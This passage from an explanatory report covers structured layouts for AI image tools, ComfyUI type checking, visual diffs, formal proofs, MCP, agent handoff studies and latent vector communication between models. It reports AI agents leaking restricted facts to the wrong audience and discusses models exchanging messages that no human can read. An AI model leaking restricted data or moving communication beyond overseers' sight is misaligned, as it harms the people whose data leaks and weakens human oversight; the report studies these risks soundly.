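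To find out how common such mismatches are, Ma and colleagues had a language model classify every issue and discussion in ComfyUI's main code repository, more than 10,000 in all. It found 753 failures in which ComfyUI accepted the connections but the components were incompatible. About 31.5% were silent, meaning the workflow finished but produced a wrong or degraded result. Four other models largely agreed with the labels, although models can agree and still be wrong. The figures cover only problems users reported, and users may not notice or report a silent failure.

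Ma and colleagues then tested whether people could find such faults. Ten participants, all with at least three months' experience of similar workflows, saw the graph, its intended behaviour, information about the model files, and either the output image or the error message. They found only 35% of the faults. The sample is small, but the result is direct evidence that experienced users can fail to find what is wrong with a complete and readable structure.

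### What canvases and visual diffs hide

A canvas displays a structure as parts that people can see and select. Open Design's blog post *The layout layer the canvas used to hide* calls a canvas an "explanation surface" because users can zoom out, see how the page is organised and refer to its sections by name. On a canvas, people could immediately see if the market poster's date overlapped the stall, without comparing coordinates.

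But the canvas may not show everything in the file. An SVG poster with an ivory background could contain a line of ivory text that a program reading the file would find but a person looking at the canvas would not see. A canvas also has no natural place to show values such as a random seed or the strength of a style adjustment.

Some interfaces are designed to hide settings. ComfyUI's *From Workflow to App* introduces a mode in which the node graph "disappears" and users see only the inputs that the workflow's author chose to expose. ComfyUI introduced the mode partly because the learning curve was "too steep" for some of the people that users wanted to share their work with. The mode makes a workflow much easier to use, but if the author exposes only three of dozens of settings, someone who sees those three can't tell from them what the others are.

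Keles complains more broadly about word processors and other editors that show the finished page while the user works. These editors blur the difference between the page and the file behind it, so people start to treat what they see as the document itself. This is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem when the page looks right and the structure is wrong. For example, a heading that is only large bold text does not appear in the table of contents.

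A visual diff highlights the differences between two versions of a picture, so there is less to read. It works well for code artefacts such as SVG files, because a browser redraws the unchanged parts identically. But the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Changing the poster's date from 12 June to 13 June would alter fewer than 1,800 of its roughly one million pixels, or less than 0.2%. A tool that ignored such small differences would miss an error that could send people to the market on the wrong day.

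With a learned renderer, a visual diff may highlight nearly everything, because changing one word can slightly alter pixels across the whole picture. Comparing the text of the two layouts avoids this, but it still shows only what has changed, so it won't highlight a date that has been wrong since the first version.

### What a schema validator can catch

A schema validator checks that a structure follows the rules of its format. For a layout, those rules might require every box to have four whole numbers and every headline to contain text. The validator checks the 320th value as reliably as the first. But it can't detect a wrong value that fits the format, such as "21 June" when the user meant "12 June".

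ComfyUI's own validator compares only the labels at each end of a wire, such as LATENT or MODEL. Ma and colleagues built a stricter checker called ComfyTy, which works out what the components require of each other:

1. Each type of node has a schema with variables. The encoding node, for example, accepts an image of height h and width w, and an encoder of architecture a.
2. The schema also describes the output. Here it is a latent of height h/s(a) and width w/s(a) with c(a) channels, where s is how much the encoder shrinks the image and c is its number of channels.
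3. Each wire requires the output of one node to match the input of the next.
4. A solver looks for values that satisfy all these requirements at once. If one node requires a to be FLUX and another requires it to be Stable Diffusion, no solution exists, and ComfyTy reports the nodes in conflict.

Ma and colleagues inserted faults into official workflows and confirmed 500 of them by running the workflows. ComfyUI's validator accepted all 500, while ComfyTy caught 66.4% and raised no false alarms on 765 workflows known to be good. On failures rebuilt from users' reports, ComfyTy caught 64 of 88 crashes but only 8 of 20 silent failures. It was therefore weakest where users most need help, because no crash alerts them to a silent failure.

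ComfyTy can also report no errors when it has checked only part of a graph. When Ma and colleagues removed the schemas for half the node types, 48% of the individual nodes still had one, but the checker made only 17.7% of its previous detections. Most of those detections had involved a few common node types. A clean result on such a graph would mean only that the checker had found no conflict among the nodes it had schemas for. It also can't detect compatible connections that do something the user didn't intend.

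Even so, its reports helped the ten participants locate 87.5% of the faults, compared with 35% without them, and choose a valid repair 62.5% of the time, compared with 30%. Participants still recognised the workflows without faults. This is good evidence that people can read a complex structure with the right help. But participants chose repairs from a list and didn't have to carry them out. People may also search less carefully when a checker has missed a fault and reports no problem.

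### When a second model explains the first

A language model can turn a thousand-word caption into a short paragraph, or answer questions about it. Because it can interpret ordinary words, it might flag a mismatch between midday sun and a dark street, which a schema validator would miss. But if one model writes the structure and another explains it, a person who reads only the explanation is trusting the second model.

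The simplest way for a summary to fail is by leaving something out. Suppose a layout has 320 values, one of them wrong, and a summary mentions 20. If the summary is no more likely to include the wrong value than any other, the reader has about a 6% chance of seeing it. A good summariser would do better by picking out unusual values. But if it was trained on similar data to the prompter, the same patterns may count as usual for both. For example, the prompter might make every stallholder a man, and the summariser might not mention it.

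A summary can also falsely reassure the user that the layout matches the request. If the user asked for plums and the layout specifies oranges, a summariser that is also given the request might write "a stall selling plums, as requested". It would be safer to give the summariser only the layout and let the user or a separate program compare its summary with the request.

When a model rewrites the structure, as in FIBO's refine mode, a mistake changes the picture as well as the user's understanding of it. The user can compare the files before and after, but a long list of differences is also hard to read, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve.

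### Narrowing what people have to trust

A deterministic view avoids some of these problems because a fixed program produces it from the file, so the same file always gives the same view. The program might list all the lettering on a poster, sort the regions by size, or show every pair of boxes that overlap. It can check all 780 pairs in a 40-region layout almost instantly. People still have to trust the program, but they can test it on files with known errors, and it will behave the same way next time. STEPS, the database system that did well with users, also generates its explanations by fixed rules.

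The designer of a simplified view decides what it leaves out. Showing how many items are hidden would help, for instance with the label "3 of 42 settings shown". If a language model writes a summary, the interface could link each sentence to the fields behind it so readers can check the important ones.

Another remedy is to check the rendered result. Text-recognition software can read the finished poster and compare its wording with the layout. Keles uses the same idea for edits. A person changes the finished page, a model proposes a matching change to the source, and the computer renders the source again to see whether it produces the desired page. The user doesn't have to understand the model's edit to see whether it worked. However, many sources can produce the same page, so a match doesn't guarantee the source will be easy to edit later.

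Showing detail on demand reduces how much text people face at once. ComfyUI lets users fold a group of nodes into one, which they can open when needed. Open Design proposes something similar for web pages as a future direction, but hasn't yet built it. A plain-text map would give each section a permanent name, a sentence about its purpose and a list of what users can edit. A user could then ask for changes to "pricing" and be sure that the name still refers to the same section after the agent has rewritten the page. If the agent writes the sentence about each section's purpose, people would need to check it like any other summary.

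### The case for giving up on readable code

If people already rely on tools to read these structures, developers might ask why they should keep the structures readable at all. *Rethinking High-Level Code as the Primary Software Artifact* (Di Santi, 2026) makes a version of this argument for software. Programming languages are a compromise between what people can maintain and what computers can run quickly. If agents can reliably write and repair programs, the version people read no longer has to be the one an organisation stores and maintains.

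Di Santi proposes two layers. People would control requirements, tests, safety constraints and examples, while agents would maintain the program itself in a form closer to the machine, such as LLVM's intermediate representation. For the market poster, people would specify the wording, the colours and a few other requirements, and agents would store the rest in whatever form they handle best.

The note includes a simple model of running costs. If a program P runs through an interpreter or another intermediary, its cost is

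T(P) = N(P) + O(P)

Here N(P) is the resources an equivalent program uses when it runs directly on the hardware, and O(P) is the overhead, which can't be negative. The total therefore can't be lower than what the fastest direct version uses. Di Santi acknowledges that this isn't a deep result. It also counts only the resources used to run a program, not the work of finding and fixing its mistakes.

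As an illustration, Di Santi timed a loop of ten million steps. It took 0.649 seconds in ordinary Python and 0.0088 seconds as compiled LLVM code, about 74 times faster. But this compares an interpreter with a compiler, and doesn't measure how much readability slows code down. A programmer could write the same loop in C, which people can read, and compile it into similarly fast code. Di Santi warns against generalising from the example and presents the proposal as a direction for research.

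### Maintenance, accountability and recovery

The first difficulty for this proposal is maintenance, because requirements rarely cover everything people rely on. Suppose the organisers regenerate the market poster every week with a new date. The awning could turn from red to blue without failing a test if no requirement mentions it. If each regeneration had a 99% chance of preserving such a detail, its chance of surviving 50 regenerations would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Di Santi lists how to verify that meaning stays the same across regenerations as an open question.

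Readable files can be hard to maintain too. *Format Transparency* points out that a word processor keeps section numbers and cross-references consistent by controlling every change. Someone editing these as plain text could easily leave a reference pointing to the wrong section. An unreadable format with a reliable editor can therefore be safer than a readable one that anyone can change. But this is an argument for good editing tools, which still need people who can repair them.

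Accountability is harder to preserve without readable files. If a poster advertises the wrong day and there is no layout to check, the organisers can't tell whether the prompter or the renderer made the mistake. A log of which agent made each change might be enough to assign responsibility, but it would be less useful for preventing the same mistake if nobody could understand what the agent had changed.

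An organisation that discards the readable version may also be unable to get it back. Keles notes that machine code loses information such as data types and the original form of loops, so nobody can reconstruct the source perfectly. A model can search for new source code that produces the same program, and a computer can check that it does. But the new source may not include the original programmer's explanations or the reasons for an odd-looking exception. Di Santi's human layer would help by keeping the requirements that somebody wrote down, but it wouldn't recover any others.

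A reversible translation, like the one between OmniLottie's commands and ordinary JSON, avoids most of this loss because agents can work in one form while people can still access the other.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Tests could replace some reading, but they cover only the cases that somebody tries. Even a function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. A formal proof covers every permitted input, and a small program called a proof checker can verify each step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

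Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. At one line per second, a person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 25 years to read them. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proofs covered cases that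 years of testing hadn't, and nobody had to read them line by line.

People still need to know what Claude proved. OpenNET explains that software automatically turned existing tests into formal specifications. A test that originally tried many particular inputs became a statement of roughly this form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, running the test program on x ends without a crash

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 specific entry points to the libraries, within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into the code). They don't establish that a library gives the right answer unless one of those checks covers the output. For example, a program could decode every picture upside down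 and still meet a no-crash specification.

A stronger specification can require correct answers as well. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format. But a person has to check that the formal version of such a standard means the same as the original document, because otherwise a valid proof could establish the wrong thing.

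Mathematical specifications are often easier to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem itself fits in a sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader who wants to know what Claude proved has to check this statement and the definitions it uses, but not the millions of lines of proof.

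Specifications can contain mistakes even when experts write them. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project to verify the mathematics of VEIL, a system presented in one of the company's papers. A mistake in the trusted base, the part that the proof takes as given, made one theorem weaker than the version in the VEIL paper. The proof checker couldn't have detected the mistake, since a proof of the weaker theorem would also have been valid. Proofs reduced the amount of text that people needed to read, but the team found most of its issues only after building a custom tool for reading and auditing the work.

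Some useful rules for posters are short and easy to check. A print shop could require each poster to use the exact wording from the order, keep all lettering inside the canvas and have no overlapping text boxes. A person would need to read these rules only once, and a program could then check 200 poster layouts against them in seconds. It would still be hard to write a formal rule for whether a fruit stall looks convincing. And if an order contained the wrong date, every poster made from it could pass these checks.

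## Does a shared structure help AI agents work together?

A structured layout keeps a poster's wording in its own labelled field, so a program can check it. AI agents can use the same fields to divide up a job. The argument for a shared structure is that an agent given a structured artefact can find one element, change it, validate the result and pass it on. An agent given only pixels must first work out what the picture contains.

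Suppose one agent handles the market poster's wording and another handles its design. If the first changes "12 June" to "13 June" in the layout, the second can compare the two versions and find the one changed line. If the first sends a new picture instead, the second has to reread the lettering and judge whether anything else has moved. Current models can usually read a date from a poster, but they can't tell from the pixels which elements the other agent meant to keep fixed.

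### Reve's calls for agents

Reve's 2.1 API lets a program work on a layout before paying for a picture. Reve documents five main calls that produce or use layouts:

| Call | What the agent sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| create_layout | A prompt and optional reference images | A layout without a picture |
| render | A layout | A picture |
| analyze | A picture | A layout of labelled regions |
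| create | A prompt, with optional images and layout | A picture and its layout |
| edit | A picture and an instruction, with optional images and layout | The edited picture and its layout |

For the poster, one agent could call `create_layout`, a second could correct the wording, and a third could move the date, all before one of them calls `render`. None of the main calls edits a layout without rendering it, but an agent can edit the text directly. Reve says callers can also repeat only the step that changed, or apply one edit to many images. It describes the layout calls as experimental and supplies an instruction file, `skill.md`, that explains the API to coding agents.

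Agents were already editing posters in SVG and HTML before Reve introduced its layouts. The layouts extend the same kind of access to pictures that a learned model draws, although an edit may then affect other parts of the picture. Reve presents this access as new, saying that agents could previously describe an image and receive it "but not work inside it", which is true of flat images but not of SVG or HTML. Reve's launch posts don't report any test of whether agents do better work with layouts than with pixels.

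The `analyze` call also reduces the difference between the two, because an agent that receives a flat picture can request a layout for it. Like the recovered layers described earlier, this layout is inferred from the finished picture and may not match the original plan.

### An image editor that an agent can operate

Agents also need a way to reach the program that holds the artefact. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

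Eisele (2026), in *Teach Your Agents to Create Hero Images with PhotoCraft*, describes using MCP to make header images for articles without an image model. PhotoCraft is an image editor, and the agent was IBM's Bob. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Eisele prepared a blank document with a company wordmark in a locked layer and an empty group for the agent's artwork.
2. Bob read the article's title and summary, then asked PhotoCraft for a list of its commands.
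3. Bob opened the prepared document and added lettering and shapes as separate layers, while Eisele could watch the canvas change.
4. Bob showed the result before saving it as a PNG picture and an editable PhotoCraft document, with a text file for the image description.

Eisele could later change the headline by hand or have Bob do it. The locked layer and the separate group also let the person and the agent look after different parts of the document, which would be hard in a flat picture.

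The structure wasn't enough by itself. Eisele also wrote a file of plain-language instructions covering the image size, the branding and what to leave unchanged. Reve's `skill.md` has a similar purpose. An agent can learn from a list of commands what it can do to a document, but not what the user wants. The evidence here is also only one person's account of a successful project, with no comparison against an agent that worked from pixels.

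### What MCP standardises

MCP standardises how an agent finds and calls a program's tools. A program lists each tool with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. If the poster were open in an editor with a tool called `move_layer`, the main part of a call might be:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "move_layer",
   "arguments": {"document": "poster_81", "layer": "date",
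                 "x": 362, "y": 220}}}
```

The editor returns either a result or an error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates malformed requests from errors that a model could correct, such as a date in the wrong format. The editor could therefore report that no layer is called "date", and the agent could look up the right name.

The version released in July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol, so each request has to make sense without the ones before it. A program that needs to keep data between requests returns a handle, such as `poster_81`, and the model includes it in later calls. One agent could give this handle to another so that both can work on the same poster. The protocol treats the handle as ordinary text, so the editor has to check who may use it and resolve conflicts if both agents move the date at once.

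MCP also leaves each program to define what its inputs mean. For example, the protocol doesn't specify whether `x` is a layer's left edge or its centre. Tool names only need to be unique within one server, and output schemas are optional.

The photo-developing program darktable also has an MCP server, with its own modules and parameters. An agent that can call PhotoCraft's tools can call darktable's in the same way, but it has to learn a different set of operations. MCP gives agents a shared way to send requests, but it doesn't convert a PhotoCraft document into darktable's settings. Reve's claim, however, depends on agents sharing the description of the picture itself.

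### Fifty-six converters or sixteen

The case for a common picture format is the same as the case for a compiler's intermediate representation. If n tools each have their own format, direct conversion between every pair, in both directions, requires

n · (n − 1) converters

With a shared format, each tool needs one converter into it and one out of it:

2 · n converters

Eight tools need 8 × 7 = 56 one-way converters to exchange data directly, but only 16 if they use a shared format. A ninth tool would require 16 more direct converters, or two more with the shared format. Three tools need six converters either way, so a shared format reduces the number of converters only when there are at least four tools.

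The calculation depends on the shared format being able to hold everything the tools need to exchange. Current schemas differ too much to guarantee this. After the edit described earlier, the poster's date has the box [362, 220, 300, 90], exactly 16 pixels below the headline. FIBO describes positions in phrases, so converting the box to FIBO's format and back would lose the exact gap.

Two formats that use boxes can also differ in precision. ByteDance's coordinates run from 0 to 999. On a picture 4,096 pixels wide, each step is about 4 pixels, so rounding can move an edge by up to 2 pixels. That shift hardly matters for a fruit stall but could be visible in a row of aligned price cards.

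Using a shared format also means converting twice. If each conversion independently preserved 95% of the details, a direct conversion would keep 95% and going through the shared format would keep about 90%. A shared format can reduce these losses by including every tool's fields, but this makes it longer, and tools may ignore fields they don't support. Liu and colleagues note that an agent working through a schema can make only the edits the schema can express. They list collaboration between tools with incompatible representations as an open problem.

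### One field, two readings

Agents can use the same schema and still interpret a field differently. In the market poster's layout, the headline's box is [112, 64, 800, 140], where the last two numbers are the width and height. An agent that read them as the right and bottom edges would make the box 688 pixels wide and 76 high.

A schema validator would accept both readings, since each gives four whole numbers and a possible box. For the date, a program that checked the geometry could report an error, because the right edge would be at 300, to the left of the left edge at 362.

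Naming the numbers `left`, `top`, `width` and `height` would solve this problem. Fields that contain ordinary words are harder to fix. One agent may take "large within frame" to mean half the picture and another a quarter, and the schema may allow both readings.

### Handing over work in JSON or prose

Experiments on business tasks suggest that structured handoffs can help agents, but less reliably than claimed. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 48 synthetic tasks to a team of agents that all used the small model Qwen3-8B. Each task mixed two mandatory requirements with preferences, background information and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule.

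Only the first agent saw the request. It wrote a handoff for two workers, which each proposed some of the settings, and a final agent, which combined their proposals. The researchers compared free text, JSON, and a stricter form of JSON in which the first agent also wrote each requirement as a rule that a program could check. If the final decision broke one of those rules, the final agent had one chance to correct it. If the new decision also broke a rule, the system declined to act.

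They also repeated the test with another model shortening the handoff to at most 120 words. No attacker was involved in the results below.

| Handoff | Requirements met | Requirement broken | Met, after shortening | Broken, after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| JSON with checkable rules | 47.9% | 14.6% | 41.7% | 14.6% |

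JSON beat free text by only three tasks out of 48 when the handoffs weren't shortened, which could easily be chance, and by nine when they were. The model that shortened the handoffs had to keep their format, which may have helped preserve the separate requirements. The study's planned statistical comparisons didn't include free text against JSON, so even the larger difference is only suggestive.

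Checking reduced the number of bad decisions but hardly increased the number of good ones. When the check prevented a bad decision, the system usually declined to act instead. This is useful if a wrong payment or access permission would cause serious harm, but a user who needs a finished poster would still have to step in.

The check was also limited by the rules it received. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues supplied a correct, digitally signed list of requirements, no decision broke a requirement, and 60.4% met them all without shortening. So the bad decisions that passed the ordinary check appear to come mainly from mistakes in the first agent's rules.

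### A correct field matters more than JSON

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied a different failure, in which an agent passes on a fact but drops the restriction on its use. For the market poster, an agent could pass on an organiser's phone number without the note that only the printer should have it.

One study compared five kinds of handoff between AI agents across 36 scenarios, including free text, a template with sections, and a schema with separate fields for facts and restrictions. The schema didn't reliably preserve restrictions better than free text, and length mattered more. When handoffs were limited to 25 words, between 25% and 39% of the restrictions disappeared completely, depending on the model, but none of the facts needed for the task did.

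In another test, each fact came with a field listing who was allowed to see it. The researchers filled in this field correctly at first, then introduced errors. The table shows how many of 48 outputs revealed something to the wrong audience.

| Field for the permitted audience | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of labels wrong | 4 | 4 |
| 30% of labels wrong | 11 | 15 |
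| Permissions reversed | 44 | 38 |

The format stayed the same throughout, so the increase in leaks came from the wrong values. When the permissions were reversed, the models leaked about as often as they did with no restrictions. A receiving agent that trusts a well-formatted field can act on a mistake in it.

Clear prose worked nearly as well as the correct field. In a separate test with the same number of outputs, the vague instruction "use discretion" led to 35 leaks from GPT-5-mini and 24 from DeepSeek. A direct instruction not to disclose the fact reduced leaks to two for each model. JSON may help by forcing the sender to be explicit, though a plain sentence can also be explicit.

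Neither experiment used images, and the models are far from the strongest now available. The results probably transfer best to requirements that an agent can state exactly, such as the poster's wording or date. They give little idea of whether agents can share a description of mood or style.

### How a fixed format can interfere with reasoning

A structured handoff could also make the sender's work worse. To guarantee valid JSON, many systems use constrained decoding, which removes any next token that would break the format. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

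p′(v) = p(v) · valid(v) / Σ p(w) · valid(w)

where valid is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for the rest, and the sum runs over every token w. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6, an opening brace 0.3 and an opening bracket 0.1. If the format permits only the brace and the bracket, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The model can no longer begin with "The", even if it was about to write out some useful reasoning.

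Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured how requesting JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX affected ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. All six open-weight models did worse on the reasoning tasks when the prompt requested a format, losing an average of 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Three newer closed models gained 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Among the open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it through constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6, so constrained decoding wasn't the main cause of the loss. Enforcement can still have a severe effect in particular cases. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics in XML, although it did slightly better than usual in JSON.

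*Constrained Decoding* (2026) defends the method more strongly, reporting that constrained decoding consistently beats unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the expected format match. But the two studies agree on the more important point, that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning freely.

### Think first, format later

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) separated the effect of JSON from the effect of longer instructions. Models attempted 100 difficult competition problems with a short prompt, a detailed prompt for prose, or a JSON schema that required the same details. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

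| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

JSON made almost no difference to Sonnet's score but lowered Haiku's by 36 points. Fan argues that a model has trouble when reasoning and formatting compete for limited capacity. The explanation is less clear for Haiku because it often ran out of tokens before finishing. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with a much larger token limit, so running out of tokens doesn't explain all of the losses.

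Haiku's result also seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that the same model did slightly better with structured formats. But Fan used only the hardest problems and a long schema with fields for known values, the approach and a check of every step. Both differences would make the model more likely to run out of tokens. The 36-point loss is therefore better evidence about demanding schemas than about JSON in general.

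Forced tool calls were worse still. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool, because it usually filled in the arguments without writing any reasoning first. This matters for agents, which may make hundreds of such calls.

When models reasoned in ordinary text before writing JSON, Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, close to the 89.0% it achieved without JSON in the same test. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating the two steps. Reve's model and ByteDance's prompter already reason before they write a layout, so a fixed format is unlikely to harm the plan much in systems like these, though the reasoning adds time and tokens.

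### Versatility, efficiency and portability

Agents can use different formats for different purposes. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between versatility (the protocol can carry many kinds of message), efficiency (it costs little to run) and portability (developers can adopt it with little work).

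Any language model can read a new request in natural language without special programming, but a model has to interpret every message. A fixed API takes little compute to run, but developers have to build support for it, and it handles only the requests they planned for.

Their proposal, Agora, lets agents change methods according to how often they communicate. For the market poster, it could work like this:

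1. The organisers' agent writes to a printer's agent in ordinary language, requesting a new date on the poster.
2. After several similar requests, the agents agree on a short document that defines the fields for a date change.
3. Each agent writes or obtains a program that handles messages in this format without calling a language model.
4. Later messages identify the document by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so both sides know which version they are using.
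5. If an unusual request doesn't fit, the agents return to ordinary language.

This pays off only if the same request recurs. If setting up the format costs S, and each message costs L in ordinary language and R through the program, the format saves money after more than

S / (L − R) messages

With invented costs of $2 for the setup, 3 cents for a message in ordinary language and 0.1 cents for a structured one, the savings cover the setup cost after 69 messages. A poster that needs one message a week would take more than a year to require that many, while a busy print shop could send them in a day.

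Agora's hash ensures that both agents have the same document, but not that they interpret it the same way. If the document doesn't define the four numbers in a box, the agents can still make the headline mistake described above, and their programs would then repeat it.

MCP has since taken a simpler approach, in which requests have a fixed form and each tool has a description that a model reads when needed. This approach is portable and supports almost any kind of tool, but a model still has to choose the tool and fill in the arguments. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets each agent publish a card describing itself. Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that A2A supports signatures on these cards but defines no equivalent protection for messages. Neither protocol defines a common way for agents to describe a picture.

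### Formats that suit agents better than people

Liu and colleagues expect agents to need their own languages, because many graphics tools and formats were designed for people. Agents might eventually develop such languages themselves. The survey's example of a language designed with models in mind is AIDL, which is used for mechanical parts. The model describes the overall structure and the relations between parts, and a solver works out the exact geometry.

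Applied to the market poster, the same approach might replace the date's vertical position with a rule:

```text
date.top = headline.bottom + 16
```

The headline ends at 204, so the solver would put the date at 220. If another agent made the headline taller, the date would move down without a separate edit. This would prevent some of the errors agents make when they have to update several coordinates individually.

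People can easily read this rule, but a poster with hundreds of such rules could contain many of the hidden dependencies described earlier. A more compact format could be even harder to follow. For example, OmniLottie's commands helped a model write working animations, but a person can't recognise token 200,532 as a position.

Liu and colleagues warn that representations optimised for agents may not be intuitive or interpretable to human designers. They recommend interfaces that translate between these representations and ones designers can understand, so that people can still inspect and edit the work. But if a language model does the translating, a designer and an agent could both approve a poster after reading different descriptions of it.

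## What is gained and lost when models exchange vectors instead of words?

Agents that share a layout still have to write it out as text, and the receiving agent has to turn the text back into vectors. A model can skip both steps by passing its vectors directly to another model. Nobody can read such a message, but it can arrive sooner and may contain details that the words would have left out.

### The case for skipping the words

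*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works on latent communication, in which models exchange vectors instead of words, that appeared by mid-July 2026. The first argument for this approach is speed, because a model that communicates in words has to write one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process them all.

Text also leaves out alternatives. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to putting the market poster's date under the headline and 0.45 to putting it at the bottom. If it writes "put the date under the headline", the message doesn't show the next agent that the choice was close, though the sender's vectors reflect both options. The sender could explain this in words, but that would take more tokens, many of them needed for grammar rather than for the task.

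Readability also matters little if nobody reads the messages. A team of agents might exchange hundreds of them while designing a poster, and the organisers may care only about the final layout, which the last agent can still write in JSON. Liu sees the best case for vectors when four conditions all hold: the agents work closely together, the user doesn't need to see the message, the models are compatible, and speed matters.

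The methods differ mainly in what they send. A few send embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. CIPHER, for example, averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Others send hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. Half of the 18 works send the key-value cache, where a model stores two vectors per layer for every token it has processed, to avoid recomputing them.

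### Seventeen bits against 65,536

Supporters of latent communication often compare how much a token and a vector can hold. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 entries carries at most

log₂(150,000) ≈ 17.2 bits

A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

The vector's capacity is about 3,800 times that of a token. Liu gives a similar comparison, with about 15 bits for a token and more than 40,000 bits for a hidden state.

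The calculation is correct but proves little. A message can contain many tokens, as Liu acknowledges, and about 3,800 of them could hold as much as the vector. A vector's capacity is also only an upper limit on the information it conveys. If the receiver reacts the same way to 0.501 and 0.502, the difference between them carries no useful information. And when both agents have read the same request, the sender's vectors can't add anything about what the user wants, only the sender's knowledge and the work it has already done.

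A large message also takes longer to move. Consider a model with 32 layers that caches 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. The cache for 1,000 tokens takes about 131 megabytes, while the same message takes about 4 kilobytes as text. Sending the cache over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about a second. Liu gives the condition for saving time as

time saved > setup + S/B + alignment + injection

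where S is the size of the message, B is the speed of the connection, and the last two terms are the time needed to convert the vectors and insert them into the receiver. Vectors can therefore be faster between two models on one machine and slower across a network.

### Sending a plan as hidden states

Interlat, which Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, sends hidden states from an agent that plans to an agent that acts:

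1. The planning agent generates a plan token by token. Just before it picks each token, Interlat saves the vector from the last layer.
2. A small trained network, the adapter, rescales these vectors for the acting agent.
3. The acting agent receives the task as ordinary token embeddings, followed by the adapted vectors between two markers.
4. It then chooses its actions in words, as usual.

The acting agent has to learn how to use these vectors. Its training minimises

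loss = task loss + a · separation loss + b · alignment loss

where a and b are weights. The separation loss rewards the agent for responding differently to the right plan and to a plan for another task, so it can't simply ignore the message. The alignment loss keeps its responses close to those it would give after reading the plan in words. During training, Interlat also replaces a randomly chosen share of the vectors, counted from the start of the message, with the embeddings of the written plan.

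Du and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The table gives success rates with a 7-billion-parameter model, including the rate for a single agent that they trained on written plans.

| What the acting agent receives | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The same plan in words | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
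| Hidden states from another task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| No message, but trained on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |

The vectors helped more than the same plan in words, but their advantage over the agent trained on written plans was only half a point on unseen tasks, less than the variation between runs. On the MATH benchmark, the agent trained on written plans scored 38.4% overall against Interlat's 36.9%, although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems, with 15.8% against 15.1%. Du and colleagues suggest that words help a model focus on easy problems but make it commit too early on hard ones.

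The planner was also trained to compress its message into eight vectors, about 1.8% of the original length, which reduced the time to produce a message from 9.19 seconds to 0.20. The headline 24-fold speed-up comes from an untrained version that cut the message to eight vectors and took 0.39 seconds.

The short messages lost much of their value. With eight trained vectors, success fell to 66.4% on seen tasks and 60.5% on unseen tasks, where sending no message worked better. The speed comparison was against a full-length written plan, and a shorter one would also have saved time.

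### Adding one model's cache to another's

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect two different models through their key-value caches. One model, the sharer, helps another, the receiver, to answer a question:

1. Both models read the question and build their own caches.
2. The system matches their tokens, since the two models may divide the text differently. It also pairs their layers, starting from the last.
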